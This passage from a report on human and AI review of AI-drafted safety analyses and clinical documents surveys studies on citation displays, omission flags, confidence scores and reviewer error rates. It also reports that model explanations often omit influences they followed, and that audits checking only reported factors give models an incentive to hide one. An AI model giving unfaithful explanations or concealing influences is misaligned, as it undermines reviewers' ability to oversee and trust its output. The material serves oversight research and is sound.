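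| Result | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or marked by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% counts every omission the software marked, even if the clinician ignored the mark. The rise in what clinicians found themselves, from 50.4% to 60.3%, could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In a language model's check of 70 of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups. The marks showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no sign that clinicians corrected more of them in the final text.

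Clinicians changed 51% of the unsupported sentences that the software had marked in red and 58% of those it had missed, so the marks can't explain why clinicians corrected more sentences overall.

False alarms may be one reason. The software marked about 25 source sentences per review, and fewer than one in five were true omissions according to the study's reference labels. The clinicians' own highlights were about as imprecise, which suggests that people disagree on what a summary must contain. On three sets of longer texts, the software had to mark between 62% and 72% of the source sentences to meet its target for missed omissions, which would save a reviewer little reading.

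A short ranked list could be easier to use. *OmitEHR* (2026) showed two clinicians the ten most likely omissions from each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. For a rival method based on GPT-5-mini, the figures were 3.3 and 0.7. The study didn't test whether clinicians with a list produce better summaries than clinicians without one.

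All these lists come from comparing a draft with its source, so they can't reveal a hazard that nobody recorded.

### Confidence scores

Confidence scores are supposed to help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what such a score means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer. A reviewer who believes this may skip the check that the company is relying on.

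An experiment with 5,151 people tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence and sources when it answered questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The displays had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and these disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured decisions as well as impressions. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the AI answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another a score for each reasoning step, a third shading on uncertain words, and a fourth none of these.

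People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% in the group without scores. People who saw scores for each step opened fewer source links and ran fewer web searches. No display made people more accurate, and all four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly.

The shading may have made the unshaded words look safe. Participants may have treated the score for each step as a check in itself. Both explanations are guesses, but either effect would be bad in a safety review, where the company wants the engineer to open the source. The scores came from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and language models are often overconfident, so better-calibrated scores might help more. Nuclear engineers may also react differently from people recruited online.

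A written flag is probably more useful than a percentage such as 71%, because it shows the reviewer what to do next. For example, in the untested system that Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose, the flag for the infusion pump is a request for a source check on low-flow cases.

### Why a model's reasons may not be the real ones

Suppose a reviewer asks the model why it classed a relief valve as "safety significant", and it replies that the valve operates at low pressure. The model generates this reply to fit the question and its earlier answer. It has no record it can read of how it reached the classification, so the reason it gives may be correct or may only sound like one an engineer would give.

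Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems more trustworthy. Researchers test this by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer, in the prompt to see whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own tests of models with downloadable weights, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The explanation in a final answer is therefore likely to leave out an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

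A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its conclusion reverses. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning texts were nearly as similar (96%) as those from pairs of runs that gave the same answer. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning did change with its answer. If the same explanation can lead to either "safety class" or "safety significant", it is poor evidence for the classification in the draft.

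A better way to find out what influenced an answer is to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with thousands of odd behaviours. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 runs. Anyone who read only the model's confident description of the code would not have known that the names had misled it.

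An auditor can test the valve's classification the same way. If raising the pressure in the prompt doesn't change the classification, but changing the valve's name from "auxiliary" to "primary" does, low pressure wasn't the main reason for it. This test requires several reruns with the original model and the stored prompt.

The auditor should also test factors the model didn't mention. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that if auditors check only the factors a model reports, the model can have an incentive to leave out an awkward one. Choosing even a small share of the factors to check without regard to the model's report removes that incentive.

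A second model can be an unreliable judge of an AI's explanations. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) tested an AI judge on assurance cases (structured arguments much like safety cases) for compliance with an EU cybersecurity law. Human experts found one language model's explanations insufficient and poorly justified, but the AI judge consistently overrated them.

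As audit evidence, a saved explanation proves only what the model wrote and, if the log records it, that the reviewer saw it. It doesn't prove why the draft says what it says or that the draft is right. The review record should contain the design data, the classification rule and the reviewer's own reason. An entry such as "Accepted, the AI explained its choice" is evidence of overreliance.

Stated reasons can still help the reviewer if they contain something to check. "I assumed that both pumps were running" is useful even if the assumption had no effect on the model's answer, because an engineer can find out whether both pumps run in that accident.

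### Which displays have evidence behind them

Showing reviewers the sources has the best support, mainly for statements that a reader can check against one passage. Lists of omissions point reviewers to more gaps, but no experiment here shows that they improve the final document. The evidence on showing confidence scores and explanations is mostly discouraging. None of these experiments used a hazard analysis or a licence application.

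| Display | Evidence | Errors it suits | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation with side-by-side source | Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers | Wrong values, added details, dropped conditions | Text about another design, omissions, errors in the source |
| Mark on unsupported statements | Clinicians corrected marked and unmarked sentences at similar rates | Unsupported statements, in principle | Whatever the checker misses |
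| List of possible omissions | More omissions in view; no clear gain in the edited text | Gaps that a source document reveals | Hazards that no document records |
| Comparison with the previous version | Not tested in these experiments | Unintended changes | Errors in both versions |
| Confidence score | No gain in accuracy; some forms raised agreement or reduced source checking | None shown | All |
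| Stated reasons | Raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike | Visible contradictions, assumptions an engineer can check | Wrong classifications with a plausible reason |

A company that can afford only one of these displays should buy the side-by-side view, and run a number search on the draft before the reviewer uses that view. The reviewer should still go through the hazard log and the list of required topics before reading the draft.

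## Carrying out the review, with and without a second AI checker

An engineer who starts with a draft that lists six hazards will probably check those six and may not think of any others. The reviewer therefore doesn't open the draft until step 3 of the procedure below. Parts of the procedure come from NASA's inspection process, which the agency uses mainly for software but which suits any documented product, according to *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (Wetherholt, 2018). None of the studies cited here tested the whole procedure.

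### The steps in order

1. Choose a reviewer who knows this kind of plant or product and took no part in the drafting. The person who wrote the prompts probably chose the source documents too, and is likely to forget the same things again. Record the reviewer's field as well as their name. NASA uses participants' areas of expertise to put together a team that can cover the important aspects of a document.

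2. List what the document must contain, using the regulations, the hazard log, recent design changes and accidents at similar plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the reason in the case of AI code review: without an outside specification, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself. For hazards, a grid works well. The hazard-analysis tool built by Tetteh and colleagues creates a slot for each control action and each of four ways it can be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. For "open the relief valve", the four are that the valve doesn't open, opens when it shouldn't, opens at the wrong time, or stays open for too short or too long a time. A reviewer can draw the same grid on paper.

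3. Check every number against its source, including the unit and any condition. A wrong number is quick to confirm, and a single wrong setpoint can cause an accident. For a tier 3 document, the second engineer also compares the draft with a separate calculation.

4. Check that each statement applies to this design, since a correctly cited passage can describe another reactor. The current equipment list and drawings will settle the matter.

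5. Look for omissions by going from the list and the source documents to the draft. Beside each item, write the number of the section that deals with it. An item without a number is an omission, unless there is a good reason to leave it out. Rereading the draft is unlikely to reveal it.

6. Compare the sections with each other, and do this after the corrections. If someone corrects the opening pressure in section 2, section 6 may still have the old figure.

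7. Record each decision with its reason, and keep every fault on the list until someone fixes it or explains why it can stay. In NASA's inspections, the author makes the corrections and confirms them with a moderator. This division suits AI drafts too. A reviewer who rewrites a paragraph becomes its author, and someone else then has to check it.

Software can enforce part of step 7. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues won't produce a PDF or send an email while its automatic checks show errors, unless an engineer enters a reason, which it stores word for word. The engineer can always read the failing version to repair it. The tool accepts any reason that isn't blank, even "ok", so an auditor should read the reasons people entered.

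Reviewers also need to challenge the reasoning in a safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) outlines a four-stage method that Kelly published in 2007. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks its form, checks that it contains enough to judge, and then tries to defeat it. For example, the reviewer might find that a test report is accurate but covers a different version of the valve. Kelly also warned that reviewers who have to dig the argument out of hundreds of pages may end up reviewing the presentation instead. This has probably happened if all their comments are about headings and spelling.

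### One reviewer or two

A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two miss different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI checkers, and the same arithmetic works for people. If the reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

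If two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of the errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that rises to 19.5%. If it is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Two engineers from the same design team probably share many assumptions, so a second reviewer from operations or maintenance may contribute more, even if that person finds fewer errors when working alone. The two reviewers should work separately and compare notes only at the end. The arrangement is failing if the second reviewer's comments always repeat the first's, or if the second reviewer rarely finds anything after seeing the first signature.

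### Reading everything or a sample

Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer gives some idea of what partial checking achieves. With a single lookup, the reviewer caught a third of the planted errors, about twice what it would have caught by choosing a line at random. With three of the nine possible lookups, it caught 48%. A good reviewer can therefore pick out the riskiest lines to check first, but this one still missed about half of the errors after a third of the possible lookups.

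Sampling is better for estimating how many errors a document contains than for removing them. If a reviewer reads 60 statements out of 2,000 and finds three errors, the whole document probably has around 100. If the team corrects only those three, it will probably release the document with around 97 errors. The estimate is unreliable if the reviewer chose the 60 statements because they were easy to check.

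### Limits on workload

NASA warns that inspectors are very unlikely to find most defects if they put in very little effort or skip their individual preparation. In software inspections, inspectors also tend to find fewer defects per page when meetings move faster, though this may be partly because people move quickly through documents with few defects.

AI drafting makes this harder by producing more to review. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, concludes that the volume makes sign-off hard to sustain as a real check. None of these sources gives a safe number of pages per hour for a hazard analysis. A company can set its own limit by timing a careful reviewer on steps 3 to 6 for a few typical sections, then moving the deadline if there are too many pages to review in time at that pace.

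This kind of failure is easy to find in the logs. Signs include a reviewer approving 40 pages in six minutes, spending the same time on every section regardless of length, or making fewer comments towards the end of a long document.

### Prompts that force engagement

Software can also make reviewers answer a question before they approve the text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people doing writing tasks with AI help. Before judging the AI's draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions in the AI's plan for the task. Another group considered what would happen if a key step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

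The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions didn't help and may have made things worse. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company shouldn't choose between prompts by asking its reviewers which they prefer.

In a safety review, reviewers might be asked, "What does this accident analysis assume about the pumps?" An engineer can then check their answers against the design. The question no longer works if every record contains the same answer, or if people type their answers within a second or two of opening the page.

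### Why AI judges miss omissions

A company that is short of engineers may want a second language model to check the first one's draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on the kind of clinical notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on a checked list from the transcript. The other had a single error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered one in 202.

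The judge read the transcript and scored each note separately. Fox and colleagues measured discrimination, the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. People may not have this weakness, since physicians in an earlier test caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

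In practice, a judge has to flag single notes without a perfect version of the same note to compare them with. Under these conditions, the ordinary judges were almost useless at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tried changing the wording, asking the judge to check completeness, taking eight votes instead of one, and using software to rewrite the prompt. These changes affected how many notes the judge flagged, but didn't make it usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

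Two methods did better. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a further step grades how serious omitting each fact would be. The model then checks the note for one fact at a time, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. In the second, the model makes the list and does the checks in one answer to a single prompt, with space to reason at length.

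| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Listing the facts helps because the model can answer "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" by searching the note, whereas "Is anything missing?" gives it no text to examine. Answering separately for each fact helped more than the list itself. When an ordinary judge got the list but still gave one overall score, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a similar list and an answer for each fact, discrimination was 0.79.

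Averaging those answers loses much of the gain. A note has about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact lowers the average by less than three percentage points. In one comparison, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same answers. Both methods flagged 2.1% of complete notes.

Even with the better methods, the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a document is complete. Suppose 10 out of 100 sections have a serious omission and the figures in the table apply. The separate checks would flag two or three of those 10 sections and two or three of the 90 complete ones. Of the unflagged sections, 7.9% would still have a serious omission, compared with 10% of all sections before the check. A reviewer who skipped the unflagged sections would miss seven or eight of the 10 sections with omissions.

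Both methods also have trouble detecting that a fact is missing from its proper place when it appears elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The equivalent in a safety analysis would be an opening pressure that appears in the description of an accident but not in the table of setpoints that operators use.

The rates changed sharply on 261 notes from commercial products. The separate checks flagged 52% of the notes with a known omission and 22% of the notes that an earlier audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the flags on cleared notes may be correct, because the audit could have missed omissions. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a known omission and 5% of the cleared notes. A company should expect to reset the threshold on its own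 documents before relying on any published rate.

All of this depends on the model having a transcript to draw its list from. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models without one by asking them to review lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, yet they readily suggested additions to complete lists. The list in step 2 therefore shouldn't come from the model's memory.

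### Planted errors in papers and software

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems on longer documents by putting 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statements about pre-registration (recording the plan before the study) and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged their absence.

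Pooling looks very effective here, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The 11 systems in the results table made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates. Some comments may describe real faults that were already in the papers, but a reviewer would have to read them to find out. Running the same model three times didn't uncover additional errors.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 systems. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the issues raised on clean copies were false positives, and mathematics was the main source. The choice of model mattered most. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught.

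Tools helped when they gave the model something it lacked. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also write and run code. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. That advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew the literature. A plant's private documents are more like the astrophysics papers, so an AI checker should have the source files as well as the draft.

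*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of AI reviews on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. These documents contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors. One fresh-session review by Opus 4.6 and one review by GPT-5.4, a model from a different developer, together found 85.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The results therefore don't establish that the checker should come from a different company than the drafter, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better checker. A smaller model from another developer was no better than the original model checking its own work. Missing functions were again hard to find, and four of the reviewers each detected between 14% and 21% of them. These rates are approximate because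 software matched the comments to the errors and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

### AI review of safety arguments

In the closest test to a safety review, Yu and colleagues gave four models three safety cases and one security case, including a safety case for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. The models produced 960 reviews, and one of the researchers rated them for usefulness, factual accuracy and detail.

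Some of the comments were good. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim that overinfusion (too much medicine) had been dealt with. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the same gap, but also flagged the underinfusion claim, which did have evidence. Two claims in the document had the same label, which seems to have caused the mix-up.

Other results were worse. The models couldn't consistently identify claims that the safety case itself marked as unfinished. When they scored the documents against the same criteria, their scores agreed about as much as they would by chance. They were least useful when judging whether the argument contained enough information, because they didn't have the supporting documents and wrongly treated references to those documents as faults.

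The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but they would still need the documents missing from this set-up. A company that gives its AI checker only the safety case should expect the same kind of false alarm.

### Shared blind spots

Two AI checkers often miss the same errors, which limits what the second can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

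Choosing models from different families offers limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, using probes that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

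The formula for two reviewers shows why. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, cuts that share to 6.8%. A company should therefore compare checkers on errors planted in its own documents and give more weight to their accuracy than to who developed them.

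Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that exposes some shared errors without an answer key. The company asks each model whether the valve opens above 200 kPa and, separately, whether it opens at 200 kPa or below. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both models get both answers backwards, each model's answers are consistent and the test misses the mistake.

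The more reliable remedy is to use evidence from outside the models. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for panels of AI judges that work without sources. When the risk of a shared mistake is high, it checks the panel's accepted claims against source documents.

### Dividing the work

Opinions from a large trial suggest that people and AI systems notice different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of organisers and reviewers at an AI conference that added AI reviews to the human ones. About 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. The division below is based on the same idea.

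| Task | A second AI can | The human reviewer still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Compare each value with its source and rerun calculations | Judge whether the source and method are right |
| Citations | Fetch each passage and flag unsupported details | Decide whether the passage applies to this design |
| Omissions | Look for each listed item in the draft | Write the list, and confirm the critical items personally |
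| Consistency | List values that conflict | Find out which is correct |
| Safety argument | Suggest objections | Judge them and look for others |
| Approval | Nothing | Decide, give the reason and sign |

The company should give the AI checker each item in a new conversation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI that judged many review comments in one conversation decided early on that a reviewer had read the wrong paper, then rejected that reviewer's later comments for the same reason, even when they were about the right paper. The prompt also shouldn't mention how many errors to expect, because *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) found that such numbers distort how many errors the model reports.

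The AI checker doesn't count as the second qualified person for a tier 3 document. It has no independent knowledge of the plant, and it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the draft. The human reviewer should see its findings only after finishing step 5, since a list of flags can narrow attention just as a list of hazards can. The log should show whether the reviewer or the AI checker found each error first. If reviewers stop finding errors that the AI missed, they may have stopped doing their own review.

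## How many errors reviewers catch in controlled tests

Controlled tests directly measure error detection by giving reviewers text with known errors and counting how many they find. In the tests below, physicians checking AI drafts found between a quarter and a half of the errors, while radiologists checking reports written by other radiologists found between 65% and 89% as a group. The gap may not be due to AI, because the tests also differ in their errors, instructions and what the reviewers could check the text against.

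### AI-drafted messages and summaries

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician got 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the error.

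According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, so 25% to 35% caught each one. Only one physician fixed all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty reply without changing a word. At least four others edited the reply but left the error in. A company that treats edits as proof of careful review would have accepted those four reviews. Of the physicians, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

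Fox and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that people, unlike AI judges, catch omissions about as often as factual errors. Four errors are weak evidence for this. If five physicians catch one error and seven catch another, the difference could easily be chance, and four other errors might have given a different pattern. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians had no source document to compare with the replies. The study also had no group checking replies drafted by a colleague, so it can't show whether AI drafting made physicians more likely to miss errors.

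Reviewers who had the source in front of them did somewhat better. Clinicians who reviewed AI-written medical summaries for Bedi and colleagues found about half of the important omissions when they worked without the software's marks. The omissions were real mistakes by the drafting model, which makes the test more realistic but the answer key less certain. A language model wrote the key. When clinicians labelled omissions in a separate set of documents, their labels matched that model's with an F1 score (where 1 is complete agreement) of 0.80 on hospital summaries and 0.66 on consultation notes. The clinicians agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.85 and 0.72. Even a very careful reviewer might therefore have scored 65% to 80% on this test, which makes the clinicians' 50% a better result than it appears.

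*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) measured errors in AI-drafted radiology reports rather than reviewers' ability to catch them. Three radiologists rated each report and found faulty sentences in 12.3% of the AI-generated reports and 11.0% of those written by radiologists. Nobody planted errors, so the study can't show how many the raters missed. The results do suggest that a low detection rate on AI drafts needn't mean the drafts contain more errors than human ones.

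*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted legal documents, argues that reviewing a draft can't reveal omissions "even in principle", because the only way to find a controlling case that the draft never mentions is to redo the research.

The medical experiments suggest that this argument is too strong. Reviewers did find some omissions, presumably because they knew what such a text should contain or could compare it with the record. But the argument does apply to drafts whose sources are too long to read in full. If the search step misses an allergy in a patient's long record, the reviewer sees neither the allergy nor a link to it. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) expects such errors to go undetected, because the only complete remedy is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Its authors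 knew of no large-scale study of the problem.

### Wrong advice from AI

Other experiments gave people AI advice on a decision. This task differs from reviewing a document, but both depend on a qualified person noticing that plausible output is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to a group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

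Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning on each case. Scores averaged 84.9% with correct recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with correct recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, and both groups had correct advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, between 23 and 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

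The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from correct recommendations helping the other group, on top of any harm from wrong ones. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare accuracy with a baseline. Correct AI support raised the chance (presumably the odds) of an accurate decision tenfold, and wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The benefit of correct recommendations may still make the tool worth having overall.

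The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which another review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

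| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions best, but even they gave wrong ratings more than half the time after seeing one. The study used no real AI system, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a clinic. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is with correct advice, which probably improved the figures in the middle column.

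### How well people find errors in each other's writing

If people also miss many errors in text written by other people, a low detection rate on AI drafts may show only that checking is hard. Radiology reports provide the most useful baseline. A report usually has a findings section, which describes what the image shows, and a conclusion called the impression. A reader can catch many errors by comparing the two, such as when the findings describe a fracture in the left hand and the impression describes one in the right.

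Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 radiology reports and asked six radiologists to find them, according to Health Tech World's *GPT-4 matches radiologists in detecting errors in radiology reports*. The senior radiologists found 134 errors (89%), and the less senior ones found 120 (80%). *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* puts the fastest reader's time at 25 seconds per report.

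Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on Chinese emergency reports and got lower figures. They planted 64 errors in half of the 100 reports, and 12 radiologists each read the full set. The worst reader found 36% of the errors and the best found 94%. Overall, the radiologists found 65%. The rate was 81% for senior radiologists, 68% for mid-level attending radiologists and 45% for residents, who were still in training.

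Detection also varied by type of error. The 12 readers caught about 73% of the mix-ups between left and right (or similar positions) but only 62% of the omissions. They caught about 55% of a mixed group of errors that included wrong dates and units, though the residents caught fewer than a quarter of these. A millimetre in place of a centimetre is easy to miss, and the same mistake in a safety analysis could make a setpoint wrong by a factor of ten.

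Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 120 errors that radiologists had made in their ordinary work. Eight people, two in each of four groups, read the 100 faulty reports mixed with 100 clean ones.

| Readers | All errors found | Omissions found | Wrong locations found | False-positive rate |
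|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 93% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 88% | 1% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 20% | 48% | 17% |

People without medical training found almost half of the wrong locations, probably because anyone can see that "left" and "right" disagree. They found only a fifth of the omissions. They also raised far more false alarms than the radiologists, so a lack of suspicion does not explain the errors they missed.

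Each group had two people, so one person can shift the average a lot. One junior radiologist found 56% of the omissions and the other found 88%. Zhou and colleagues also left out disputed reports and any error that a reader could confirm only by rechecking the image. The 78% and 80% therefore apply to errors visible in the text, and the test would not have included a report that describes the wrong finding consistently throughout.

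Fox and colleagues cite one more baseline, in which two physicians judged whether clinical notes contained an error. One judged 81% of the notes correctly and the other 69%. These figures include error-free notes that the physicians correctly passed, so they are not detection rates. All the errors were wrong statements rather than omissions.

Comparing these results with the much lower 25% to 35% on AI-drafted messages is unfair in several ways. The radiologists only had to find errors, whereas the physicians had to notice them while answering messages. Many of the errors in the radiology reports contradicted another part of the same page, and some were only spelling mistakes. Half of the radiology reports had errors, compared with 22% of the AI replies.

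None of these experiments ran a fair test, which would give two groups the same text with the same errors and tell one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that an AI did. The experiments show that people miss many errors in AI drafts, but not that they would have caught those errors in a colleague's draft.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can rely too much on AI advice even when it contains no fluent text. In the mammogram experiment, the advice was a single category, and most of the radiologists who saw a wrong one still followed it. Fluent writing might make the problem worse by leading reviewers to lower their guard. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this common explanation plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Even if it is right, a company shouldn't expect to solve overreliance by making drafts look rough.

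There is better evidence for anchoring, in which people start from the answer in front of them and don't move far enough away from it. The radiologists could see every image and were free to ignore the suggested category, but even wrong suggestions shifted their ratings. The physicians who edited a faulty reply without removing the error also fit this pattern, because they improved the text they were given and didn't ask what a correct reply would contain.

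However, the mammogram experiment can't separate anchoring from trust. The readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which is a sensible reason to rely on the system more. A third group that rated each image before seeing the suggestion would have helped to separate the two. Making a reviewer list the hazards before opening the draft similarly records their judgment before the AI's output can influence it, although these experiments didn't test that step.

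None of these experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so none tested whether time pressure makes reviewers miss errors. Comparisons between studies don't help much. The fastest of Gertz's radiologists spent 25 seconds on a report, Shen's spent between 109 and 193 seconds, and Bedi's clinicians spent more than 11 minutes on each summary. Detection was lowest in Bedi's study, presumably because the documents were longer and the errors harder to see. Ample time therefore doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

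The rarity of errors can't explain these results either, because errors appeared in 22% of the patient replies, 30% of the last 40 mammograms and half of the radiology reports. In visual searches, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are scarce. If the same is true of document review, a reviewer who sees one faulty draft in 50 may do worse than the volunteers did. Shen and colleagues warn that their detection rates come from a deliberately error-rich test and don't describe routine practice.

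Reviewers may also lose the skill to spot errors if AI does the drafting for years, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test this. Experience often helped. Shen's senior radiologists found 81% of the errors and the residents 45%, and in the mammogram experiment the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the least experienced. It didn't always make a difference, as Zhou's junior radiologists did as well as the senior ones. Still, junior engineers who never write a hazard analysis themselves may not develop the judgement that senior engineers have. Short courses don't seem to replace experience, since the physicians in Pakistan lost accuracy despite 20 hours of training.

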